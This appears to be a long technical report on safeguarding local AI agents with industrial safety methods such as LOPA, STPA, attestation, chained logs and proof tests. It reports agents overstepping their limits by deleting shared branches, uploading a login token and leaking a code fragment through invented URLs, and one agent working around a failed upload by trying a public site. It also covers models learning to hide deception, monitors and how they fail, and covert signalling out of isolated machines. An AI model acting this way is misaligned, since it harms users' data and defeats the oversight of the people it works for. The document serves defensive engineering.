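People who ran Qwen models at home had noticed odd addresses before Cohere did. *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a November 2026 guide from InsiderLLM, collects several of their records. In August, one user reported that a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B had fetched made-up addresses on an Alibaba file store 16 times in one session, instead of the documentation page it had named. Another user wrote a plugin just to block such addresses and logged 367 attempts by a compressed copy of Flash-Next.

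These records make the training explanation more plausible. The addresses contain dates and tracking codes, like entries copied from a working system's logs. They also include the word "routify", which Alibaba's coding software uses as the name of the company's internal gateway to its models. But the addresses belong to a different host from that gateway, and no public evidence connects the two.

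The logs record sixteen requests in one session, far more than Cohere's rate of one in 100,000 would suggest. Both figures could be right, because the home users were running other copies of the models on other tasks, and an agent that fails to fetch a page is likely to try again. But a rate from one set of tests may be wrong by orders of magnitude for an office that does different work, and the requests can come in bursts.

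Models other than Qwen also invent names. InsiderLLM cites a test of 16 code-writing models in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the software packages that commercial models named did not exist. For open models, the figure was 21.7%. An office that replaced Qwen with another model would therefore still need to block its agent's network access.

### Two network rules that failed

A network block is one of the simplest layers an office can install, and it would have stopped every request described above. InsiderLLM tried several ways to build one on ordinary Linux machines, using a stand-in program for the agent, and two that looked correct failed.

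One used systemd, the software that starts and supervises background programs on most Linux systems. Its settings can restrict which network addresses a program may contact, as Ctrl.blog's *systemd application firewall* explains. InsiderLLM put network restrictions into a "user unit", a settings file that applies to a single user's programs. The file was supposed to cut off the network, but all the traffic still got through without an error, probably because a user's own copy of systemd lacks the privileges to impose such a restriction.

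The other was a firewall rule meant to accept traffic from every account except the agent's. It also refused the last packets of every other user's connections. Linux probably no longer links those packets to an account, so they did not match the rule. An owner whose other programs began to malfunction might well switch off the whole firewall, including the protection against the agent.

A test lasting a few seconds would have revealed either fault, but reading the settings would not. The systemd restriction had a PFD of 1 from the moment it was installed. The formula for hidden faults would have given a much lower figure, because it assumes that a device works at first and breaks later. A new layer therefore needs a proof test before the office relies on it, and another after each system update.

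Someone should also test, from the agent's own account, that a connection to a forbidden address fails and that the agent can reach everything it is supposed to reach. A third check, from an ordinary user's account, would have exposed the faulty firewall rule.

### Deleted branches and a leaked fragment

Some agents have done damage that a safety layer they lacked would have prevented. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and describes a case based on it. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

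The model was hosted, but a local model with the same login could have done the same thing. The missing safety layer was a limit on what that login could do. If the server had blocked deletions from the agent's account, the misunderstanding would only have annoyed the user briefly. In another case from the log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A sandbox that kept the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented this.

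In one near miss, a legitimate upload to an internal drive failed, and one of Anthropic's agents then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The permission classifier stopped it. An isolated office that blocks more of its agent's routes should expect more of these workarounds, so a new block on one route is a reason to test the others.

InsiderLLM describes the clearest case of data leaving a machine, a small leak documented in a bug report from a project called Crow. Crow's agent used a tool that displays web pages. In one run, the agent called this tool 11 times with invented addresses on the same Alibaba file store, and the tool fetched every one from the internet. One address included a fragment of the page the agent was working on, a line of code with a few numbers in it. The project's author checked all 11 addresses and found no other file content and no passwords.

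The missing layer was a network block on the display tool. The harm was trivial, but the route matters because a request to read a web page sends the server the page's full address, including anything the agent has put in it. A firewall that blocked uploads but allowed downloads would have let the fragment through. The missing block also let the server's error page reach the model, which mistook it for part of its own work.

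### Incidents that nobody sees

All of these records exist because someone was checking what the agents did. KIberblick notes that the upload attempt was discovered only because Cohere could see the calls its sandbox had blocked. Anthropic's cases come from a company that monitors its own agents, and the home users' figures come from people who read their logs out of interest. An ordinary office does no such checking and would probably have no record of these events.

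The bias is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. The owner of a wrongly deleted file will usually notice that it is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose users notice eight in ten wrong deletions but only one in twenty leaks. If the two were equally common, the reports would contain 16 deletions for every leak, and an office that relied on them to set priorities would spend far too little on securing its network.

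Logs of blocked actions are also biased because they record a layer's successes but not its failures. Twenty refused connections show that the firewall had to act at least 20 times, but a connection it wrongly allowed looks like ordinary traffic. A layer that has stopped working blocks nothing, so the owner of the broken systemd restriction could have mistaken a year of empty logs for a good sign.

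Publicity also skews which models get reported. After October, owners of Qwen models knew which addresses to search for, so reports about Qwen are likely to increase whether or not other models behave better. Few of these reports include the number of tasks the agent had completed, and 367 attempts can't be converted into a rate without that number.

An office can correct some of this itself by recording every connection, allowed or refused, on a separate device such as its router. It can then compare that record with the list of addresses the agent was supposed to use. It can also compare snapshots from before and after a task to find changes that nobody requested. Both comparisons can reveal failures missing from the layer's own log, and neither requires showing client files to anyone outside the office.

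## Audits, accidents and disputes over the method

British regulators have twice audited how companies apply layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to fuel tanks. The audits checked the reasoning and figures in the companies' studies but could not test the predicted accident rates, because explosions like the one at Buncefield are far too rare.

### What two audits found

After that explosion, companies sent the regulator LOPA studies of their own tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) collects figures from 15 of these studies and examines seven in detail. The reviewers had to take each company's description of its site at face value, so some of their criticisms may be mistaken.

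The studies' estimates of how often trouble starts varied widely. The initiating events added up to 11.8 a year, or about one a month, in one petrol study, and to 0.000235 a year, or one in about 4,300 years, in a study of ethanol tanks. The petrol site had 192 deliveries a year and the ethanol site had 14, which explains only about a 14-fold difference, while the totals differ about 50,000-fold.

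The ethanol study treated an overloaded ship as a chain of three mistakes, multiplied their chances (0.001, 0.001 and 0.1), and estimated that an overloaded ship would cause trouble about once in 700,000 years. Based on frequencies like this, the company concluded that it needed no further protection. Chambers and colleagues doubted that such mistakes were independent, and suspected that the company had also counted the third as a protective layer.

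The most common fault was copying figures from the IEC 61511 standard without showing that they suited the site. None of the 15 studies explained how the company had found its initiating events. Only one repeated its calculation with different values, and it varied a single input.

Some errors understated the risk and others overstated it. In the petrol study, two supposedly separate layers used the same control computer, and the company had no data to support its low estimate of the chance of ignition. It calculated that it needed a system at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. With more realistic values, Chambers and colleagues arrived at SIL 3, but they also suspected that the company had overestimated how often its staff would make mistakes. They settled on SIL 2 as a minimum, relying more on expert judgement than on the calculation.

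*A discussion of some common pitfalls in the application of layer of protection analysis* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the next round of studies, which the regulator requested from 50 British sites after publishing guidance. Companies supplied more evidence for their figures than before, but the same kinds of fault recurred. Some companies took their ignition probabilities from blowouts on offshore platforms. One engineer's only justification for the error rates was that the company had always used them. Operator error dominated many of the results, but no study listed a human-error specialist on its team.

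Several of the mistakes have close equivalents in an analysis of an AI agent. Neither audit discusses AI, so the last column of the table is an adaptation.

| Mistake in a tank study | Effect on the calculated risk | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two colleagues' error rates of 0.001 each | Up to 1,000 times too low | Multiplying the miss rates of two similar guard models |
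| Reading a valve's 0.011 chance of failure per delivery as a yearly rate | About 120 times too low | Reading a failure rate per task as a yearly rate |
| Taking credit for leak detectors not yet installed | About 40 times too low | Taking credit for a policy engine that only records decisions |
| Taking credit for staff training and emergency procedures | 10 times too low | Taking credit for an instruction such as "never delete client files" |
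| Counting a gauge as the cause and its own alarm as a layer | About 3 times too low for that cause | Counting the model as the cause and its check of its own work as a layer |

Despite their flaws, 11 of the 15 studies in the first audit recommended a shut-off system built to the standard, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good outcome in the circumstances. LOPA can apparently lead to sensible decisions even when the final number is badly wrong, as long as the analyst favours adding protection. The ethanol study is more worrying because its errors supported doing nothing.

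### Buncefield, layer by layer

The Buncefield explosion tests the idea behind LOPA, that separate safeguards rarely fail together. It isn't a case of the method itself failing, because it happened before British depots adopted LOPA. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales.

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began to fill Tank 912 with petrol. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the control-room screen kept showing the same level while the petrol rose. Three alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. Supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act, and their only gauge screen could fully display just one tank at a time.

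A separate high-level switch should then have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves, but it also failed. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01 and injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position after each test. The manufacturer didn't make this clear. The installers thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch could pass a proof test and then be unable to operate because the lever had stayed in, or fallen into, the wrong position. The usual formula for hidden faults doesn't allow for faults that the test itself introduces. An office should therefore make checking that its policy engine is enforcing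 the rules the last step of a test.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on August 31. That is a rate of about 50 times a year, compared with the one failure in ten years assumed in the earlier petrol-tank example. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle again. They didn't always record the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often it occurred. As the COMAH Competent Authority points out, the faults in the gauge and the switch each made the depot depend more on the other device, but management never examined the two together. An independent audit had not corrected this.

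Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, notes that the final alarm and the automatic shut-off both depended on the same switch. The depot appeared to have six safeguards: three gauge alarms, the final alarm, the shut-off and an emergency stop button on the control-room screen. Nobody had ever connected the button, and the other five safeguards depended on just two sensors.

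An office should count the parts that its safeguards depend on. If a policy engine, a guard model and a user alert all receive information about an agent's actions through one connection in the harness, an action that bypasses that connection bypasses all three.

The depot had no leak detectors, and its staff learned of the overflow from tanker drivers and members of the public who saw the vapour. An isolated office can't count on outsiders to notice a leak of its files in the same way.

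### An attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, intruders deliberately attacked a plant's safety system. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* describes the target as a large refinery and petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The intruders put malicious software, later named Triton or Trisis, on a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. According to Dragos, a company that investigates attacks on industrial systems, the software specifically targeted this make of controller, Schneider Electric's Triconex.

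Two safeguards should have blocked the attack. The controllers accept new instructions only when someone turns a physical key to "program", and engineers are supposed to keep the safety system on a separate network. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that somebody had left the key in the program position and that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network.

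On August 4, a controller detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider Electric's Kling says that a mistake in the malicious software led to the detection and that the attackers probably didn't intend a shutdown. More careful attackers might have avoided detection, so an analyst couldn't give much credit to a layer that depends on the attacker's mistakes.

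According to a press account reposted on the InfoSec News mailing list, the safety system had also halted the plant in June, but people blamed a mechanical glitch. Investigators found the intruders' software only after the August shutdown. According to the same account, the intruders could have disabled the safety systems and then used other software to make the plant's equipment malfunction. They would then have caused the demand on the safety layer and removed that layer at the same moment, which no calculation based on average failure rates can represent.

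For an agent, the equivalent of the key is the administrator's login that can change the policy engine's rules. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and to display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. An office could likewise keep the administrator's password off the agent's machine and show a warning whenever enforcement is off. It should also investigate any unexplained block or crash as a possible attack. Investigating is harder in isolation. The plant's owners had help from the manufacturer, a security company and the US government, but an office bound by privacy rules may not be free to let outsiders see its machines.

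### Leveson's objection to counting failures

Parts failed at Buncefield, but Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, argues that many modern accidents happen without any part failing. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says that software does what its developers intended, which turns out to be unsafe, rather than wearing out or stopping at random. In her view, most losses involving software come from flawed requirements, because the developers made wrong assumptions about the plant or didn't provide for some situation. If so, a failure probability doesn't measure the main cause of these losses.

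The main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. When the liquid in another vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas. This was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

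None of the protective devices failed. In terms of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the system that closed the outlet worked correctly, yet it helped to cause the explosion. Earlier incidents at other Shell sites had shown that the changed catalyst could react, but Shell Moerdijk didn't act on them.

Safeguards for agents can interact just as badly. Suppose a policy engine blocks a command halfway through a task, and the office's software responds by restoring the folder from a snapshot. If a lawyer has been editing a brief in that folder since the task began, the restoration erases those edits. The agent's command, the block and the restoration all followed the rules. Nobody would have found the problem by estimating the layers' probability of failure on demand (PFD) more accurately.

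Leveson proposes treating safety as a problem of control instead of failure. The resulting method, STPA, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. Next, they identify when each control action would be dangerous, and finally they look for how this could happen. For the office, "restore the folder" would be a control action, and the diagram would show that the snapshot tool receives no information about the lawyer's edits.

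The best evidence that STPA finds more hazards comes from a fertiliser plant that had a fire. Before the plant opened, an expert team had completed a HAZOP, the process industry's usual study of how conditions could deviate from normal. The team made 436 recommendations but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply during a trip, which contributed to the fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire later found the problem with less than half the people and time. This is only one plant, and the comparison was mainly with HAZOP, not LOPA. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

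### Design rules and cautious credits

The rules that LOPA users follow already partly answer this objection, since a low failure rate alone isn't enough for a layer to receive credit under IEC 61511. Chambers and Pearson also tell analysts to use conservative values where the evidence is uncertain or missing.

The standard's limit on credit for ordinary controls applies even to a careful calculation. The company with the 192 petrol deliveries used detailed models of equipment and human error to calculate a PFD of 0.079 for its gauge alarms and the supervisor who answers them. Chambers and colleagues replied that 0.1 was the lowest it could claim. They were also wary of companies rating a system already in use, because the owner of a system with programmable parts seldom has enough records of how its developers worked. A simple hard-wired system is easier to justify. An office that downloads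 a guard model has the same problem as the owner of a programmable system, while a short rule that blocks all outgoing connections is closer to the hard-wired system.

The limit can be read as an allowance for mistakes in the requirements. Suppose a share u of dangerous situations falls outside what a layer's designers provided for, and the layer misses a share p of the rest. Then:

PFD = u + (1 − u)p

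If u is 0.05 and p is 0.001, the PFD is about 0.051. A credit of 0.1 is still safe, but a claim of 0.01 would be too low by a factor of about five, even though tests of the situations the designers anticipated would support it.

This reply works for a layer that does nothing when it should act, but not for one that causes the accident, as at Moerdijk. An analyst can enter such an event as an initiating event only after somebody has thought of it, so Leveson's criticism is still valid there. But Leveson measures risk by how well the controls enforce limits on a system's behaviour, which doesn't give a yearly accident rate. An office that has used STPA to find a dangerous interaction still has to decide how much protection it needs, and LOPA is one way to do that. Using STPA first and then LOPA therefore seems more useful than treating them as rivals.

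### Whether the method transfers to AI

Some AI researchers doubt that anyone can apply this kind of engineering to very capable systems. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject other fields' safety practices. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, previously worked at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe to the sun's outer atmosphere.

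Those colleagues knew exactly what their device had to do and under what conditions. They could predict its performance from its parts and check those predictions against test measurements. Byrnes argues that none of this is possible for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could write a specification for it, because its value would lie in doing things that nobody had yet thought of.

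Byrnes argues that specifying only what the system must not do doesn't solve the problem, because a clever system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and nobody knows how to make one reliably obey the spirit of the list. Gradual testing doesn't solve it either, because no safe test can reproduce the situation of the first AGIs with a real opportunity to seize power. Byrnes still considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum, but says the field hasn't worked out how to apply them.

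In the comments on the post, one reader cited Leveson's methods and suggested specifying the unwanted outcomes and the conditions in which they could occur. Troynikov proposed building limits around things that engineers can measure, such as electricity and computing power. Engineers can build a very reliable power cutoff switch for a data centre without predicting what the AI inside will do.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), which states that it doesn't speak for the whole institute. Its author, who assessed risks at ExxonMobil, thinks traditional safety methods mostly fail for AI that is smarter than people, because safety engineers usually have years or decades of records and a detailed model of how accidents happen, while AI developers have neither.

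The most useful idea the article borrows is the distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them when it has a reason to. If they then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to conceal deception instead of giving it up, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

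The article also compares the risk accepted at refineries with the estimated risk from AI. A well-run refinery accepts at most a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a death from any single source. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. The article describes the comparison as rough, since the survey figure covers a whole field and isn't a yearly rate. It concludes that safety layers would do little against a hostile superintelligence, and that the safest course is not to build one until the science is much better.

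### Which objections apply to today's local agents

The audits' criticisms apply fully to an office, which has even less history to draw on than a fuel depot and whose safeguards share more parts. Leveson's objection also applies, because policy engines, snapshots and harnesses are all software, and an office may combine them in ways that none of their developers foresaw.

Byrnes' argument about specifications applies in part. Nobody could list the right action for every file in a law firm, so there is no engineering basis for claiming that the agent will always act correctly. A list of forbidden commands is already weak for the reason Byrnes gives. When one method is blocked or fails, today's agents sometimes try another, like the one that turned to a public site after its upload failed. But disconnecting a laptop from the network prevents uploads even if nobody foresaw the command. Troynikov's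 suggestion fits limits like this well, and a local agent's owner controls the machine, the network and the power.

Unfamiliar situations are already a problem too. In the same discussion, Byrnes distinguishes a system that is reliable in familiar conditions from one that is robust when they change. A car could succeed 99.99% of the time on a dry indoor track and almost never in cold rain. Byrnes considers language models much more reliable than robust, and notes that years of work haven't produced one that nobody can trick. A guard model's test results are therefore evidence only of how it handles work like that in the tests. Hidden failures are also a concern already, because an office can't easily find out whether a developer trained a downloaded model to pass the kind of test the office plans to use.

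The arguments about extinction and the lack of a second chance concern much more capable systems. After most accidents with a local agent, an office can restore a backup, compensate a client and change a rule. It can also choose a target that it may be able to test. According to the MIRI article, the physicist Arthur Compton would have quit the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million. Showing such a rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about a million independent trials without a failure, each resembling an event that has never happened, and LOPA cannot help in such a case.

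The two cases overlap, because a layer's reliability depends partly on what the agent can do. A sandbox that contains one model may have a flaw that a later model can find, which is another reason to rerun the safeguards' tests whenever the agent changes. A bank's transfer cap is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on the laptop's software, though a more persuasive agent might talk its user into raising the cap.

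## Standards and ways to inspect safeguards without reading private data

A protective layer counts as a safeguard only if someone can check that it still works. An inspector can look at everything at a fuel depot, but a law firm's records of an agent's work are full of clients' business, and privacy rules may keep out the people best able to judge them. Still, much of what an inspector needs to know isn't private, such as whether the policy engine is running, which rules it loaded and whether it blocked a test command.

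### Attestation

Attestation is a statement, signed by a machine's hardware, of which software the machine is running. It depends on a security chip that holds a signing key and never releases it. It also depends on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the file changes. An auditor could check an office computer in these steps:

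1. As the computer starts, each program takes the fingerprint of the next one before running it. This continues from the first start-up code through the operating system to the policy engine and its rules.
2. The chip combines each fingerprint m with a running value R, so that the new value is H(R, m), where H is the hash function. Programs can add to R but can't set it back without a restart, so a program can't remove its own fingerprint.
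3. The auditor sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs R and the random number together.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and checks that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out a replay of an old answer. The auditor then compares R with the value that the approved software would produce.

The calculation uses no client files. The exchange also works without a network, because the auditor can carry the number in and the answer out. A second device in the office could run the same check every morning.

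The chip can also withhold the key to the client files unless R has the approved value. An agent then can't open those files on a machine that started without its policy engine, even if nobody reads any report. Updates are inconvenient because new software produces a new value, which locks the office out until somebody approves it.

An approved attestation value doesn't prove that a safeguard works. A policy engine that lacks a rule for the email archive can still produce the approved value. If the setting that switches an engine from enforcing rules to only recording decisions is in a file that isn't fingerprinted, the value is the same in both modes. The value is measured when the software starts, so it doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the running engine. An office could also show the auditor an approved laptop while its agent works on another one. The owner has physical possession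 of the machine and may be able to tamper with the chip.

Using attestation to confirm that a safety layer is running matters more when the layer misses few harmful actions. Suppose a policy engine is off 1% of the time and misses 5% of harmful actions when it is on. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.06, and attestation that always caught the engine being off would lower this only to 0.05. If the engine missed just 0.1% of harmful actions when on, the same attestation would lower its PFD from about 0.011 to 0.001.

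Attestation can also show whether old test results still apply. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that any change to a prompt, policy, model or tool requires retesting whatever it affects. If the office includes fingerprints of all its prompts, policies, models and tools in its test report, an auditor can check whether the report describes the agent now running.

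### A log that reveals tampering

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, include tamper-evident logs among the things needed to establish who or what was responsible for an agent's action. The usual design is a chain. For each entry, the logging software adds a random number to the text and takes the fingerprint of both, f. It then combines f with the chain value c of the entry before:

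cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, fₙ)

Suppose a log records that the agent opened a brief, the policy engine blocked an upload, the user switched enforcement off, and the agent uploaded the brief. If the user later deletes the third entry, anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the value stored with the final entry no longer follows from the value before it.

A user who controls the whole file can hide a deletion by recalculating every value after it, so the office has to copy the latest chain value to a place the user can't alter. With a common hash function, the value is 64 characters long, so a colleague could keep it on another device or on paper. Two solo lawyers could hold each other's values without learning anything about each other's clients. If they exchange values once a day, either could still rewrite the current day's entries without being detected, but not earlier ones.

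The chain also lets an auditor check the whole log without reading it, because this takes only the fingerprints. The auditor can then choose entries for the office to open. The random number stops anybody from working out the text of the unopened entries by guessing it and comparing fingerprints. If the office has to erase a client's data, it can delete the text and the random number but keep the fingerprint, which leaves the chain intact.

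Opening log entries at random is a poor way to find a rare event. If 50 entries in a log of 5,000 record forbidden actions, an auditor who opens 299 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 6%. A plain label on each entry, such as "upload blocked" or "enforcement off", would help by letting the auditor ask for all the entries of the worrying kinds.

A log can be incomplete or false even if its chain is unbroken. The log holds only what other software sends it, so a connection that bypasses the harness leaves no gap. An attacker who controls the harness can make it record that the agent read a calendar when it read a client file, and the chain will still be valid. Someone can also cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter valid chain, unless the office has saved the latest value elsewhere. Even when the chain reveals a deletion, it can't restore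 the deleted text.

### Tests that report only pass or fail

A proof test gives direct evidence that a safety layer blocks forbidden actions, which attestation and logs do not. For an agent, the test can use a made-up client file, so even a complete failure exposes no private data. Every hour, software running under the agent's account could try to upload the file to a forbidden address. The report would contain only the time, the software version and whether the upload was blocked.

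How quickly a failed test leads to action matters more than how often the test runs. Suppose a policy engine silently stops working about once a year. If a failed hourly test shuts the agent down automatically, the fault lasts half an hour on average and adds only about 0.00006 to the engine's probability of failure on demand (PFD). If someone has to act on the result and reads the reports only once a month, the same fault adds about 0.04, roughly 700 times as much. The separate program that runs the test should therefore also be able to stop the agent.

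Those figures cover only faults that the test can reveal. An auditor could find more by supplying a large set of tests and having the software pick from it at random, which would also make it harder for the office to tune its rules to the test.

The report could safely include a few totals, such as the number of tasks, tool calls and blocked actions. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures usually lack a denominator, which these totals would supply. The totals would reveal little about any client, although a well-informed opponent might infer from a sudden jump in a small firm's total that the firm was preparing for a trial.

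### What a visiting auditor can add

All these checks run on equipment that the office controls, so an outsider should occasionally confirm that their results can be trusted. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can supply a fresh random number for the attestation, recalculate the log's chain, and try dangerous commands that the office has never seen. If the safeguards catch all 29 varied commands of one kind, the visit would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for that kind of accident. The auditor should choose the machine and the day, because the office may otherwise prepare one laptop to pass the audit.

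An auditor can ask many of the most useful questions without seeing clients' files, such as who knows the administrator's password, whether the agent can reach the browser that stores it, and what happened after the last failed test. When a question does involve clients' files, a confidentiality agreement may not be enough. A law firm might need a client's consent before it shows privileged papers to anyone, so it should plan the audit around fingerprints, labels and invented files.

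A yearly visit is a weak check by itself, because a fault that starts the next day can go undetected for a year. The Buncefield fuel depot had an independent audit, but the combination of faults that led to its explosion remained uncorrected. Visits are better for checking whether the hourly tests can be trusted.

### Monitoring records that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic each resolved the 2026 dispute over retention by building a system that searches for dangerous patterns without letting staff read customers' data. Both systems cover only hosted models.

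Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* goes through the implementation guide for OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. When a classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to cloud storage the customer controls. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it earlier. OpenAI keeps an index pointing to the record but no copy of it. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

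Automated systems then examine related records together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees with the decision can investigate using its own records and can share some of them in an appeal.

The sampling rule limits what the system can detect. Suppose an attacker spreads a plan over ten requests, none suspicious enough to flag, and the rule keeps one ordinary exchange in ten. The system needs at least two of the requests to link them, and the chance that it keeps that many is about 26%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but any rule that keeps less than the full record has this weakness.

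OpenAI began rolling out the system in phases on September 22, 2026, and its developer documentation now lists it as an option for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A second version stores encrypted records on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review. The documentation also describes a separate arrangement, Safety Retention, under which staff may read exchanges that classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on particular customers and models after written notice, so a customer needs to know which of the three arrangements applies to its account.

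Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also keeps prompts and responses in the customer's cloud storage. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses and that the customer's security team can load it into their usual alert software. The monitoring is also meant to catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database.

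The alerts go to the customer, whose own staff handle them from there, according to Anthropic. Banks had pressed for this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large American banks worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. The system depends on someone being ready to act on an alert. A bank has staff to do this at night, but in a small office the alert may go to the same person whose agent caused it.

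The system has been in public beta since November. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's platform is planned.

Customers of both systems need reason to believe that the program reading their decrypted records is the approved one and sends out nothing else. Attestation could provide part of that assurance. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that attestation can support strong safeguards without routine access by staff. Tetali also lists remaining problems, including software updates, appeals and where to draw the boundary of what customers must trust. A customer who has checked the program's fingerprint must decide again whether to trust it whenever the provider changes its detector.

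### Why these systems stop at the network's edge

Neither system can monitor an agent that runs on downloaded weights, because the classifiers examine only exchanges with the provider's hosted models. A machine without a network connection also can't write records to cloud storage or receive new detection rules.

An office could run its own detector on the chained log, but it would have to write or buy it, keep it up to date, and do without what a provider learns from attacks on other customers.

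Connecting the machine just enough to send an alert or a test result can still expose private data, because a connection can carry whatever the software at either end allows. Anthropic learned this when the one address it permitted became a route for stealing files. Even if the link carried only one bit an hour, malicious software that controlled the hourly test could choose when to report a failure, and the pattern of passes and failures would carry 24 bits a day. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, so it could get out in under three days.

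That leak would be slow and easy to notice, since an office should not ignore a dozen failed tests a day. But once any signal leaves the machine, its owner can no longer claim that nothing can. For most offices, the better compromise is probably to have someone read a monthly total from the screen and report it by telephone. People outside would get the news later, but the automatic shutdown would still work on site.

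### Whether an AI model can carry a safety function

Checks like these can show that a safeguard is present and working, but an engineer who wants a safety integrity level (SIL) for it must also satisfy a standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers three ways AI can be connected with a safety function. The office examples in the table are adaptations.

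| Use of AI | Example for a local agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside the safety function | A guard model blocks harmful actions | Nobody can fully specify or inspect how it decides |
| An ordinary safety function around an AI system | A policy engine or firewall limits the agent | The rules may omit something |
| AI used to develop a safety function | A coding agent writes the policy engine | The engine may contain mistakes that its owner can't recognise |

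TR 5469 is a technical report, and the testing company Nemko explains that such reports give guidance and impose no requirements. Nobody can claim a SIL by following it. It does usefully sort AI techniques into three classes. Class I techniques fit existing safety standards. Class II techniques don't fit them fully, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. For class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

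The draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which the process industry's version is based, uses the same classes. According to the draft scope published by BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard will apply on its own to class I and together with a second document, TS 22440, to class II. The clause does not provide for class III and sets no special SIL for class I or II.

A short decision tree that an engineer can read in full probably belongs in class I. A language model with billions of weights, whose verdict can change with the wording of a request, looks to me more like class III.

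 The committee that finishes TS 22440 may take a more generous view.

TS 22440 covers the same three uses of AI, according to BSI, but it is still unfinished. The comment period on the draft of its third part, which gives worked examples, closed only on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The new edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 on May 29 and lists November 13 as the close of voting. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

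Until then, the 2010 edition applies. Its table of software techniques lists AI for correcting faults in a running system as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. That use is much narrower than judging an agent's actions. But an office still has no practical way to claim even SIL 1 for a language model that acts as a guard, because the rest of the standard requires evidence that is unavailable for such a model.

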